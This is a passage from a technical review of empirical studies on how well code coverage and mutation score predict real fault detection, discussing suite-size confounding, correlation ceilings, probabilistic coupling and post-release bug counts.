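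Hutchins and colleagues also found that, for 73 of the 130 faults, the tests written specifically to reach poorly covered code were more than twice as likely to detect the fault as the tests in the original pool.

Namin and Andrews (2009) asked whether coverage improves fault detection directly or only because higher coverage requires a larger suite. In the C and C++ programs they studied, of up to 5,680 lines, coverage was sometimes correlated with detection when suite size was fixed. Size and coverage together predicted detection better than size alone, and the relationship was again non-linear. Chen and colleagues report that Namin and Andrews found that large suites with low coverage and small suites with high coverage were unattainable in practice, which makes the effects of size and coverage hard to separate.

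### Random sub-suites of five Java systems

Inozemtseva and Holmes counted twelve earlier studies, eight of which found that at least one kind of coverage had some correlation with a test suite's effectiveness independently of its size. Most of the twelve used small programs. Their own experiment used five Java systems with 80,000 to 724,000 lines of code: Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents; the Closure compiler for JavaScript; the HSQLDB database; the JFreeChart charting library; and Joda Time, a date and time library.

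They proceeded as follows:

1. Take all the tests that a system's developers wrote.
2. Draw 1,000 random sub-suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, then 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000, stopping when the system has too few tests. This gave 31,000 sub-suites across the five systems.
3. Measure the line, branch and modified condition coverage of each sub-suite. The last of these is a strict criterion similar to MC/DC.
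4. Run each sub-suite on mutants made by PIT, a mutation tool for Java.
5. Compute the correlation between coverage and mutation score, first across all sizes and then for each size separately.

Each sub-suite has two scores: a raw score, which is the ordinary mutation score, and a normalised score, which counts only the non-equivalent mutants in lines that the sub-suite runs. Suppose the mutants are evenly spread, suite A covers half of the code and kills 80 percent of the mutants there, and suite B covers 60 percent and kills 70 percent. B has the higher raw score (42 percent against 40), but A has the higher normalised score. The raw score depends partly on how much code a suite runs, while the normalised score measures only how thoroughly the suite checks that code.

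The correlations are measured with Kendall's τ, which depends only on how the suites rank. It is the share of suite pairs in which the suite with higher coverage also has the higher mutation score, minus the share in which it has the lower score. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.94 means that the two rankings agree for 97 percent of pairs, and a τ of 0 means that they agree for half.

These are the correlations with size ignored. The ranges span the three kinds of coverage:

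| System | Tests | Line coverage of the full suite | τ with raw score | τ with normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 1,415 | 67% | 0.94 | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| Closure | 7,947 | 76% | 0.95 | 0.83 to 0.84 |
| HSQLDB | 628 | 27% | 0.79 to 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 1,764 | 54% | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.53 |
| Joda Time | 3,857 | 91% | 0.85 | 0.80 |

When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sub-suites of the same size, the correlation always fell, though by very different amounts:

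- For Joda Time, it fell to essentially zero.
- For Closure, it also fell to essentially zero with the normalised score.
- For Apache POI, the correlation with the raw score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size and the kind of coverage.

The correlations were generally moderate for raw mutation scores and low for normalised ones. For Joda Time, choosing the better-covered of two equally large suites would be little better than choosing at random. For Apache POI, the better-covered suite would have the higher raw score between 73 and 93 percent of the time.

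Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that much of the apparent link between coverage and effectiveness exists because high-coverage suites contain more tests. Chen and colleagues dispute that suite size is a confounding variable. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, found little evidence of confounding by size in tests written by language models.

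### What the normalised score leaves out

The essay *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* objects that the normalised score cannot measure effectiveness. If every test killed all the non-equivalent mutants it reached, every suite would have a normalised score of 100 percent, whether it ran a tenth of the program or all of it. Coverage would then have no correlation with the normalised score, even though a suite that ran more code would detect more faults.

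A low normalised correlation is not good evidence that coverage is useless, because dividing by the mutants that a suite reaches removes the most obvious benefit of coverage, which is reaching more code. The normalised correlation then shows only whether suites that run more code also check it more thoroughly, and there is no strong reason to expect this among suites of equal size. But normalisation does not explain the whole result, since fixing the size also lowered the correlations with the raw score, and for Joda Time it removed them.

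HSQLDB's negative correlation means that its higher-coverage suites killed a smaller share of the mutants they reached. Inozemtseva and Holmes attribute this to tests that run a lot of code but kill few of the mutants in it. HSQLDB is also odd because its full suite ran only 27 percent of the lines but killed more than 99 percent of the mutants. That is possible only if nearly all the mutants were in code the tests ran, or if the coverage tool and PIT counted different code.

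Treating every mutant that survived the full suite as equivalent also affects the two scores differently. A sub-suite cannot kill a mutant that the full suite misses, so for raw scores this only changes the denominator, by the same amount for every sub-suite of a system. The ranking of the sub-suites, and therefore τ, stays the same.

Treating mutants that the full suite does not detect as equivalent removes them from the normalised score, even if the tests reached them. The full suite therefore scores 100 percent by definition, however weak its assertions are. Inozemtseva and Holmes expected little harm if the removed mutants were a random sample, but acknowledged that they might not be. For example, developers who often test for off-by-one errors would kill most mutants of that kind, so few of those would count as equivalent.

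### Why the kind of coverage made little difference

Line, branch and modified condition coverage gave almost the same correlations. Sub-suites that ranked high on one measure also ranked high on the others, with a τ of 0.91 or 0.92 between each pair. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that the stricter measures add little information and that developers may as well use the simplest. They also suggested that the MC/DC requirement in aviation may raise costs without necessarily raising quality.

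The figures of 0.91 and 0.92 pool suites of all sizes from all five systems, so they are high partly because large suites score high on every measure. The plots for individual sizes support the conclusion better, since the three measures form similar clouds of points.

The suggestion about aviation goes further than the evidence. The sub-suites rarely reached very high coverage, and four of the five full suites ran at most 76 percent of the lines. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about suites that meet every goal of a criterion, as aviation suites must, or about the steep rise above 90 percent that Hutchins and colleagues found. Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge that they may have missed such a rise, but argue that it would be of little use to most developers because such high coverage is very difficult to reach.

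### One suite from each of several hundred projects

At the same conference in 2014, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce reported a strong correlation between coverage and mutation score in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*. They argued that developers seldom choose between several suites for a program, but have one suite and want to know whether it needs more work. The researchers therefore compared suites from different projects.

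The researchers started with 1,254 open-source Java projects, of which 729 had tests. Many of these did not compile, had failing tests or took more than an hour to analyse, so the sample may be missing some large projects with thorough suites. They obtained both line coverage and a mutation score for 232 projects. They repeated the analysis with suites from Randoop, a tool that generates tests at random and uses the results of earlier calls to guide later ones.

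The table gives Kendall's τ between coverage and mutation score across projects. A block is a sequence of statements with no branch in or out. Path coverage here includes only paths within a single method.

| Coverage | Developers' suites | Randoop suites |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Branch | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Block | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Path | 0.67 | 0.49 |

For developers' suites, a τ of 0.82 means line coverage and mutation score rank about 91 percent of pairs of projects the same way. Gopinath and colleagues also fitted a straight line, which predicts a mutation score of 0.87 times the line coverage. A project with 50 percent coverage has a predicted score of about 44 percent.

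They report an R² of 0.94 for this line, which they forced to pass through zero on the grounds that tests that run nothing kill no mutants. R² then compares the prediction errors with each score's distance from zero rather than from the average score. This makes it much higher, so the 0.94 doesn't mean that coverage explains 94 percent of the differences between projects. If coverage and mutation score were completely unrelated, and both varied around 80 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, an R² computed this way would still be about 0.97. The rank correlations don't have this problem and are a better guide to the strength of the link.

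A simple model explains why line coverage predicts mutation score so well. If each of a program's *n* lines produces *k* mutants, and a test kills every mutant in a line it runs, then a suite with line coverage *c* kills *cnk* of the *nk* mutants, so its mutation score equals its line coverage. In the real projects, the number of mutants was almost proportional to the number of statements. Branch coverage fits the model less well because it gives a branch with one statement the same weight as a branch with fifty.

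Under this model, line coverage may predict mutation score better than it predicts the detection of real faults, which would limit the finding. *Coverage and Its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) points out that mutation tools spread mutants evenly through a program, while nobody knows of a general rule for where real faults are. Jain and colleagues' study of individual files also fits the model, since coverage barely predicted mutation score once they counted only the lines that tests ran.

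Gopinath and colleagues found that adding suite size, measured in lines of test code, did not improve predictions based on line coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes doubted this result because size and coverage are correlated and the model already included coverage. A simpler reason to expect size to matter less across projects is also that a count of tests, unlike coverage, does not adjust for the size of the program. A suite of 300 tests might run all of a small library but only a fraction of Closure.

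### Comparing suites and judging one suite

The two studies differ in what they compared as well as in what they found:

| | Inozemtseva and Holmes | Gopinath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 5 | 232 for line coverage |
| Suites per program | 5,000 to 7,000 random sub-suites | The developers' own suite, and one from Randoop |
| Suite size | Fixed within each comparison | Different for every project |
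| τ between coverage and raw mutation score | From about 0 to 0.85 | 0.82 for line coverage of developers' suites |
| Practical question | Which of two suites for this program is better? | Does this project's suite need more work? |

Both results can be true. If mutants are spread evenly over the code, tests that cover 20 percent of a project's lines can kill at most 20 percent of its mutants. A project with 90 percent coverage will almost certainly have a higher mutation score, unless its tests check very little. Two random selections of 100 tests from Joda Time differ much less in coverage, so which one kills more mutants depends mostly on the tests' inputs and assertions.

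Groce and colleagues distinguish two claims. The strong coverage hypothesis is that coverage correlates at least moderately with fault detection among realistic suites, and that the correlation is not due to something as simple as suite size. The weak coverage hypothesis requires a correlation only among suites produced in different ways, such as by different people or tools. This correlation may have a common cause, such as a better testing method that improves both coverage and fault detection. Random sub-suites of one suite are relevant to the strong hypothesis but not to the weak one, because they differ only by chance.

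Their own data show how much this distinction can matter. They tested two versions of SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in the Firefox browser, with a tool that generates random JavaScript programs. For each version they produced 192 suites, running the tool for 30 minutes each time. Half of the suites came from the ordinary tool and half from a modified one that varies the kinds of program it generates, a method called swarm testing. In this experiment the outcome was the estimated number of real faults detected, and the table gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlation with branch coverage:

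| Suites compared | SpiderMonkey 1.6 | SpiderMonkey 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All 192 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary tool only | about 0 | 0.29 |
| Swarm testing only | about 0 | slightly negative |

Coverage predicts almost nothing within each method in three of the four cases, though it looks moderately useful when all the suites are pooled. Most of the overall correlation exists because swarm testing tends to produce both higher coverage and better detection. A researcher could still use coverage to choose the better of the two methods, but it would help little in choosing between two suites from the same method. Groce and colleagues note that few people would need to make the second choice.

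A team with only one test suite learns the most from coverage when it is low, because tests cannot detect faults in code they never run. Coverage becomes less informative as it rises. Across all the projects Gopinath and colleagues studied, τ between line coverage and mutation score was 0.82, and the two measures ranked about 91 percent of pairs of projects the same way. Among the 41 projects whose developers' suites had at least 80 percent line coverage, τ was 0.46, and the measures agreed on about 73 percent of pairs.

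## Whether holding suite size fixed is a fair comparison

Inozemtseva and Holmes found that fixing suite size weakened the link between coverage and mutation score, while Gopinath and colleagues found that size added nothing to their predictions. Holmes and Gopinath later worked with Chen and others on a paper about the disagreement, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They argue that size is not a confounding variable and that drawing random suites of equal size is a misleading way to control for it.

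They also discuss a second conflict, about real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues reported in 2014 that mutation score correlates with the detection of real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) found in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that most of this correlation disappears when suite size is fixed.

### Mutation score and real faults

Papadakis and colleagues used 231 faults from Defects4J and 68 from CoREBench, a similar collection for C programs. For each fault, they pooled the developers' tests with automatically generated ones. They then drew 10,000 random suites at each of 20 sizes, from 2.5 to 50 percent of the pool, and recorded each suite's mutation score and whether it detected the fault. They also drew 10,000 suites of varying size, up to 20 percent of the pool.

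Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when size was fixed.

Mutation score looked more useful in another comparison from the same study. Among suites of equal size, the top 10% by mutation score had a significantly higher detection rate than the full set for 138 of the Java faults and 59 of the C faults. For those faults, the average gain was 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. So despite the weak correlations, a tester choosing between suites of the same size would do well to pick the one with the highest mutation score.

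### Why the number of tests is an odd thing to fix

Developers write tests to exercise a new feature, reproduce a bug or raise coverage. Chen and colleagues point out that developers do not aim for a particular number of tests and cannot know whether 10 or 1,000 would be enough.

Suite size also depends on how a developer packages the tests. T1 to T4 for `fee` could be four test functions or one function with four assertions, so the same checks could give a suite size of 4 or 1. Just and colleagues found that developers exposing a fault were as likely to strengthen an existing test as to add a new one. Chen and colleagues recommend that researchers who care about size because tests take time should measure the time directly. For generated tests, this means giving each method the same time budget.

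Random draws also differ from the way people and tools build suites. Randoop extends earlier tests that ran properly and stops building on those that did not. EvoSuite evolves a suite by favouring changes that bring it closer to its coverage goals. In both tools, new tests depend on earlier ones, whereas in a random draw each test is picked regardless of what the tests already chosen cover.

### Four causal diagrams

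A confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither affects the other. If size is a confounder, fixing it removes a misleading correlation. But the same drop in correlation can occur under other causal relationships. In this table, an arrow means "affects":

| Causal diagram | What happens | Effect of fixing size |
|---|---|---|
| size → coverage; size → detection | Adding tests raises both, and coverage does nothing itself | Removes a misleading correlation |
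| size → coverage → detection; size → detection | Adding tests helps partly by raising coverage | Leaves the benefit of coverage |
| coverage goal → size → detection; coverage goal → detection | Pursuing coverage leads developers to write more tests | Hides part of the benefit of pursuing coverage |
| care → size, coverage and detection | Careful developers do better on all three | Removes part of the influence of care |

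The function `fee` illustrates the third diagram. A developer who has only T1 sees that branch coverage is 50 percent and adds T2 to reach the other branch. If the first line of the function is mistakenly `f = 6`, T2 exposes the fault. The suite grew from one test to two because the developer wanted more coverage, and comparing only suites of one test would miss this benefit.

In the random-draw experiments, however, the researchers chose the size first, so size did affect both coverage and detection. When Inozemtseva and Holmes pooled suites of 3 tests with suites of 3,000, much of the correlation came from the differences in size, and fixing the size was a reasonable correction. The objection is stronger when someone applies the result to developers' own suites, whose size may result from pursuing coverage.

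Suite size does not always have much influence on mutation score. Zhao and colleagues had language models write a separate suite for each Java method, without controlling the suites' sizes, and then combined the suites for 100 methods at a time. The correlation between the number of tests and mutation score was between −0.11 and 0.10, depending on how they calculated the scores. They attribute the stronger effect of size in earlier studies to drawing tests from a project-wide pool. Each test in such a pool checks a small part of the project, so a larger sample checks more parts. The number of tests written for a single method is more likely to reflect how much there is to check.

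Al-Ahmad and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between the number of test functions and mutation score in suites for Python classes. Adding tests to a suite never reduces the number of mutants it kills, so the extra tests did not cause the lower scores. Models may write more tests for classes that are harder to test. Because of this possible confounding, neither study shows whether adding tests for a given method would help.

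Suite size is still a sensible concern when one suite is much larger than the other. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), a study of test oracles, compares some runs that use the same tests, so size cannot explain any difference between them. It also compares suites of 4 and 81 tests for one module and 43 and 1,708 for another, and for these it reports mutants killed per test as well as the total.

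### Two predictors that rise together

If coverage and size always rise together, no experiment can show which of them accounts for better detection. In a talk about the paper, Chen and colleagues gave the extreme case where the two are equal. Predicting detection as 100 times size then gives the same answers as predicting it as 100 times coverage.

A less extreme case shows why a drop in correlation is hard to interpret. Let *c* stand for coverage, *d* for detection and *s* for size. The standard formula for the correlation between coverage and detection with size held constant, called a partial correlation, is:

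(r_cd − r_cs × r_sd) / √((1 − r_cs²)(1 − r_sd²))

Suppose coverage and size each have a correlation of 0.6 with fault detection and 0.9 with each other. Holding size constant reduces coverage's correlation with detection to 0.17, and holding coverage constant reduces size's correlation to the same value. A researcher who held only size constant might conclude that size explains the effect of coverage, although the same reasoning would support the reverse.

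Chen and colleagues recommend asking how much coverage improves a prediction of fault detection that already uses suite size. Papadakis and colleagues did a version of this for mutation score. They found that models using both suite size and mutation score predicted fault detection significantly better than models using only one of them.

### The ceiling on correlation with a yes/no outcome

A suite either detects a given fault or doesn't. The usual (Pearson) correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, and a yes/no outcome can't rise in a straight line with mutation score. The correlation is therefore well below 1 even if every suite above some mutation score detects the fault and every suite below that score misses it.

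Mark Gradstein calculated the limit in *Maximal correlation between normal and dichotomous variables* (1986). If mutation scores follow a normal distribution and a share *p* of the suites detect the fault, the highest possible correlation is:

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2π × *p* × (1 − *p*))

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. The formula gives these limits:

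| Share of suites that detect the fault | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.58 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.47 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.27 |

Gradstein argued that researchers should judge an observed correlation against this limit rather than 1. A correlation of 0.27 is weak by the usual rules of thumb, but it could be the highest possible value if 99 percent of the suites detect the fault. Kendall's τ, which Papadakis and colleagues also reported, has a similar problem because a yes/no outcome produces many ties.

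In a random draw, suite size determines *p*. Suppose a pool has *N* tests, of which *K* detect the fault, and a researcher draws *n* of them without replacement. The number of detecting tests in the suite follows a hypergeometric distribution, and the chance of drawing at least one is:

*p* = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* tests from *N*. For `fee`, the pool has four tests and only T4 detects the mistyped comparison. A suite of two tests therefore detects it with probability 1 − C(3, 2)/C(4, 2) = 1 − 3/6 = 1/2.

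Chen and colleagues apply both formulas to Closure-100, a fault in the Closure compiler. Its pool has 6,068 tests, 23 of which detect the fault. A suite with 10 percent of the pool leaves out any particular test 90 percent of the time, so it leaves out all 23 with probability of about 0.9²³, or 0.09. It therefore detects the fault with probability 0.91, which limits the correlation to 0.56. The table applies the same calculation to the other sizes for which they report a correlation:

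| Suite size (share of the pool) | Chance of detecting Closure-100 | Highest possible correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 15% | 98% | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 99.4% | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The observed correlation falls by almost three-quarters, but it stays between 55 and 59 percent of the limit, so nearly all of the decline comes from the fall in the limit. Mutation score is about as informative for the largest suites as for the smallest, although it is far from a perfect predictor at any size.

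For other faults, the highest possible correlation is even lower. Nearly 2,000 tests, or 42 percent of the pool, detect Chart-24, so every suite drawn at the four sizes detected it. Chen and colleagues set the correlation to zero because the outcome did not vary. When suites contain 10 percent of the pool, the limit is below 0.1 for 15 percent of all 231 faults. A typical correlation taken over all these faults and sizes is therefore weak evidence about mutation score.

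Fixing the size can also raise the correlation. For the fault Lang-51, which only one test in the pool detects, the correlation was 0.39 when size varied from 0 to 20 percent of the pool, but between 0.57 and 0.70 at the four fixed sizes. Chen and colleagues count this as evidence against size being a confounder, since fixing a confounder should weaken the correlation for every fault. The result also contradicts their statement that controlling for one of two closely related predictors necessarily weakens the other.

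Lang-51 also shows the formula's limits. A suite containing 5 percent of the pool has a 5 percent chance of including the one test that detects the fault, so by the formula the correlation should be at most 0.47. The observed correlation was 0.57, so the mutation scores did not follow the normal distribution that the formula assumes. The formula is therefore a good warning about small correlations but a poor way to correct them. Chen and colleagues advise against dividing an observed correlation by its supposed maximum.

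The correlations were weak for another reason besides the ceiling. Papadakis and colleagues scored how similarly each mutant and each real fault behaved, from 0 to 1. For half of the faults, at least one mutant scored 0.9 or more, but only about 1 percent of all mutants scored above 0.5. A suite's mutation score therefore depends mostly on mutants that behave little like the fault in question.

### Which objections apply to the 2014 coverage study

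The ceiling does not apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes's study. They measured the share of thousands of mutants that each suite killed, which can take many values, and they found ties were rare. Kendall's τ could have reached 1 if coverage had ranked their equal-sized suites perfectly, so the ceiling does not explain why the correlation for Joda Time was nearly zero.

The objections to random draws do apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who chose tests without regard to what the earlier ones covered and measured size by counting test methods. Their results describe random selections from a finished suite and may not hold when a developer writes tests to reach uncovered code. They acknowledge that correlations cannot establish the direction of causality, but they also use suite size to explain the link between coverage and fault detection. This explanation is a causal claim, and only some of the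 four diagrams support it.

The overlap between coverage and size also makes the results harder to interpret, but not meaningless. Coverage still varied among suites of the same size, and for Apache POI it remained a useful guide to the raw mutation score. Fixing the size is a fair way to test whether coverage helps to choose between two random suites with the same number of tests, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether a developer should try to raise coverage.

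### Selecting tests by coverage, by mutants or at random

Chen and colleagues propose a comparison in which size is a result of pursuing coverage. They used the 231 Defects4J faults from the Papadakis study, but only the tests that developers had written. For each fault, they built suites as follows:

1. Try tests in random order and add the first one that meets a new goal, such as running an uncovered piece of code or killing another mutant.
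2. After each addition, record the number of tests and whether the suite detects the fault.
3. Stop when the suite meets every goal that the available tests can meet.
4. Repeat this 100 times for coverage and 100 times for mutants.
5. Use the hypergeometric formula to calculate how often a random suite of the same size would detect the fault.

On average, selecting tests by coverage or by mutants did better than random selection for suites of the same size. Until the suites reached full coverage, selecting by coverage did at least as well as selecting by mutants. This agrees with the 1994 experiment by Hutchins and colleagues, who selected tests in a similar way but used planted faults.

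A test suite that kills every mutant detects more faults than one with full coverage, but it is also considerably larger. To separate the effect of killing mutants from the effect of size, Chen and colleagues tried two ways of adding tests after reaching full coverage. One added a second set of tests that achieved full coverage on its own. The other added tests that killed new mutants. Adding tests that killed new mutants gave the highest detection rate at every size, so the benefit of using mutants doesn't come only from having more tests. Google combines coverage and mutation testing in a similar way.

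The researchers also examined the effect of shortening a suite to save time. They began with suites that detected the fault and kept only enough tests to preserve either the coverage or the mutation score. Most suites reduced by mutation score still detected the fault, while those reduced by coverage lost a substantial part of their ability to detect it. For `fee`, a team could cut the four tests, T1 to T4, down to two without losing branch coverage, but only one of the three pairs that preserve it includes T4.

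This experiment is good evidence that coverage is useful for choosing among existing tests, but weaker evidence that it helps in writing new ones, because each pool already contained a test that exposes the fault. The experiment also measures suite size by the number of tests, even though the authors object to that measure. A test that adds coverage probably tends to run more code than an average test, so a suite chosen by coverage may take longer to run than a random suite of the same size. A comparison at equal running time could show a smaller advantage for coverage.

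### Probabilistic coupling

Chen and colleagues also propose a measure, called probabilistic coupling, that avoids both correlations and repeated sampling. It is the share of tests meeting a given test goal that also detect a given fault. It estimates the chance that a developer who writes a test for that goal will find the fault.

Their example has four tests, four goals and one fault:

| Goal | Tests that meet it | Probabilistic coupling |
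|---|---|---|
| g1 | All of them detect the fault | 1 |
| g2 | One detects the fault and one does not | 0.5 |
| g3 | None of them detects the fault | 0 |
| g4 | No test can meet this goal | 0 |

The score for the whole set of goals is the highest value, which here is 1. Taking the maximum prevents goals in unrelated parts of the program from lowering the score, the way irrelevant mutants lower mutation score.

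For the mistyped comparison in `fee`, three tests make the decision true and one of them, T4, detects the fault, so the true branch has a coupling of 1/3. Only T2 makes the decision false, and it misses the fault, so the false branch has a coupling of 0. Branch coverage therefore scores 1/3, which is also the chance that a suite selected by branch coverage from these four tests includes T4. The mutant that changes `>=` to `>` has a coupling of 1 because only T4 kills it.

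Across the 231 faults, the highest coupling closely approximated the detection rate of suites that met every goal. It is only an approximation because it doesn't account for how goals overlap. If two goals each have a coupling of 0.5 and different tests meet them, a suite that meets both will often have more than a 50% chance of detecting the fault.

Researchers have since used the measure to locate faults. *Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation* (2023) ranks possible locations on the assumption that mutants strongly coupled to a fault are likely to be close to it.

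Probabilistic coupling does not adjust for suite size. Mutation testing usually sets many more goals than coverage does, so it has more chances to include one with high coupling, but meeting all those goals also takes more tests. A team comparing the two criteria would still need to consider the effort the extra tests require.

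## Coverage and faults that occurred in real software

Most coverage experiments use mutants or planted faults because real faults are scarce. Researchers have studied real faults in two ways. Some take a fault that developers have fixed, run test suites on the version that contained it, and check whether suites with higher coverage are more likely to detect it. Others measure how much of a project, file or statement the tests cover on a given date, then count the bugs reported or fixed there afterwards.

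Researchers can run test suites on a known fault to see directly whether each suite detects it, and they can build as many suites as they need. But this method covers only faults that somebody has found and reproduced, and the suites are often artificial.

Counting later bugs involves developers' own test suites and measures what developers care about most, the faults their tests missed, but it provides less evidence about causes. Widely used code attracts more bug reports, and developers may test it more for the same reason. Complex code may also get more tests and contain more faults. Both effects would make well-tested code look worse than it is. Conversely, careful developers may write both better code and more tests, which would make coverage look useful even if the tests never found anything.

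### Running suites on known faults

Frankl and Iakounenko (1998), in *Further Empirical Studies of Test Effectiveness*, used eight versions of a program that configures antennas for the European Space Agency. Each version had more than 10,000 lines of C, while earlier experiments of this kind had used small programs or planted faults. For each version, they generated very many random test sets, measured branch and all-uses coverage, and recorded whether each set detected a fault. Ahmed, Gopinath and colleagues (2016), in *Can Testedness be Effectively Measured?*, cite this experiment as one of several in which coverage and fault detection are strongly related only at very high coverage. Hutchins and colleagues had found a similar steep rise in fault detection with planted faults.

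Just and colleagues examined the tests that developers add when they learn of a fault. For each of their 480 pairs of suites, which differ only in the fault-revealing test, they checked whether that test also raised the suite's line coverage or mutation score:

| Effect of the fault-revealing test on line coverage | Pairs | Pairs in which it also raised the mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 222 (46%) | 209 (94%) |
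| Did not raise it | 258 (54%) | 153 (59%) |
| All pairs | 480 | 362 (75%) |

In more than half of the pairs, a developer who looked only for uncovered lines would have had no reason to write the test that reveals the fault. This is partly because the suites left few uncovered lines in the classes in question.

Mutation score was more sensitive, but often only slightly. Tests that raised coverage killed 28 additional mutants on average, compared with 2 for tests that did not, 40 percent of which killed none.

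Kochhar, Thung and Lo (2015), in *Code Coverage and Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied two Java systems of more than 100,000 lines each: HTTPClient, a library for web requests, and Rhino, a JavaScript engine. They began with about 300 bug reports per system that other researchers had checked by hand. After dropping bugs that they could not compile, test or link to a single fix, they had 67 for HTTPClient and 92 for Rhino.

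For each bug, the researchers ran the test generator Randoop on the repaired version of the program for five minutes. They then randomly drew five smaller suites, each with 0.2 to 10 percent of the generated tests.

| | HTTPClient | Rhino |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tests, smallest to largest suites | 7 to 3,967 | 8 to 4,059 |
| Average line coverage, smallest to largest suites | 7.5% to 37.4% | 6.4% to 27.1% |
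| Correlation of detection with line coverage | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Correlation of detection with branch coverage | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Correlation of detection with number of tests | 0.70 | 0.37 |

These are high correlations for a yes/no outcome, but the largest suites had about 500 times as many tests as the smallest, and the researchers did not hold size fixed. For HTTPClient, the number of tests predicted detection better than coverage did. Chen and colleagues compared equal-sized suites on Defects4J, which gives better evidence that coverage itself helps.

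The experiment also provides little evidence about well-tested programs, since even the largest suites left most lines uncovered. And because Randoop ran on the repaired version, the tests' expected results came from correct code, which a developer looking for an unknown fault would not have.

### Coverage and later bug reports

Kochhar, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Code coverage and postrelease defects*, compared 100 open-source Java projects of 5,000 to 238,000 lines of code. For each project, they took a release at least six months old, measured its combined line and branch coverage, and counted the bugs listed for it in the project's issue tracker. Average coverage was 38 percent.

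Spearman's rank correlation between coverage and the number of bugs was −0.06, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.56). Dividing the number of bugs by the lines of code changed the correlation to 0.16, also not significant. With only 100 projects, the study can't rule out a modest effect. By the usual approximation, the data are compatible with a true correlation between coverage and the number of bugs anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.14.

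One version of the analysis did give a significant result. When the researchers divided each project's coverage by its complexity, the correlation with the number of bugs was −0.36. This is weak evidence for coverage, because total complexity grows with a project's size, so large projects get low values on this measure and also have the most bugs. When the researchers also divided the bugs by lines of code, the correlation was 0.18 and no longer significant.

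The same study compared 33,798 individual files. Coverage again had almost no correlation with bugs (−0.02), and the researchers concluded that it has no impact at this level. Their totals suggest otherwise. The last column here comes from dividing their bug counts by their line counts:

| Coverage of the file | Files | Bugs | Bugs per 100 files | Bugs per 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 20,212 | 588 | 2.9 | 27 |
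| 30% to 60% | 2,734 | 84 | 3.1 | 22 |
| 60% to 80% | 3,644 | 78 | 2.1 | 16 |
| 80% or more | 7,208 | 91 | 1.3 | 14 |

Files with at least 80 percent coverage had about half as many bugs per line as files with less than 30 percent. The correlation is still tiny because more than 97 percent of the files had no bugs, whatever their coverage. If no file had more than one bug, the files in the top and bottom rows alone would give a correlation of only about −0.05, despite the twofold difference. When bugs are this rare, a correlation near zero doesn't show that coverage makes no difference.

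Kochhar and colleagues also fitted a regression that controlled for a file's complexity, number of recent changes and dependence on other classes. Each additional percentage point of branch coverage was associated with 0.3 percent fewer bugs, which amounts to about 26 percent fewer over the whole range from 0 to 100 percent coverage. Controlling for complexity matters because complex files tended to have higher branch coverage (correlation 0.32) and slightly more bugs (correlation 0.10).

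The file-level data leave out most of the bugs. The researchers could trace at most 37 percent of the projects' 2,266 bugs to particular files, because developers often don't mention a bug's number when they fix it.

A 2009 study by Mockus and colleagues also found mixed results for two commercial systems. According to Kochhar and colleagues, coverage had a small negative correlation with later defects in a call-centre system from Avaya but a positive one in Windows Vista. When Mockus and colleagues adjusted for other factors, higher coverage was associated with slightly fewer defects.

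In *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality*, Gren and Antinyan (2017) studied a product with more than two million lines of code at a large telecommunications company. They kept only the 680 files whose unit tests covered either everything or nothing, both at the start and at the end of a release cycle of about a year. For each file, they counted the defects found after unit testing by integration tests, system tests or customers.

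The correlation between coverage and defects was −0.17 for statements and −0.19 for branches, so coverage accounted for 2.9 and 3.6 percent of the variation in defects, which Gren and Antinyan consider very small. Most files here also had no defects, so these percentages don't measure how many fewer defects the covered files had.

They held three meetings, each with 10 to 14 software designers, to find out whether developers test some kinds of file more than others. They learned that the amount of testing depended mostly on personal conviction, and they found no sign that it depended on a file's size or complexity. They assumed that the covered and uncovered files were similar in other respects and did not adjust for size or complexity. Short, simple files are easier to cover completely, so some of the weak correlation may come from differences in size and complexity.

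### Covered and uncovered code in the same program

Comparing parts of the same program avoids many differences between projects. Ahmed and colleagues made such comparisons within each of 49 open-source Java projects. They ran each project's tests on the code as it stood on 1 December 2014 and recorded which statements the tests covered and which mutants they killed. They then followed each piece of code through later versions and counted the bug fixes that changed it, stopping at the first change that was not a bug fix.

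The table shows the average number of later fixes. For anything larger than a statement, the figures are per line.

| Piece of code | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| Block | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Method | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Class | 0.45 | 0.32 |

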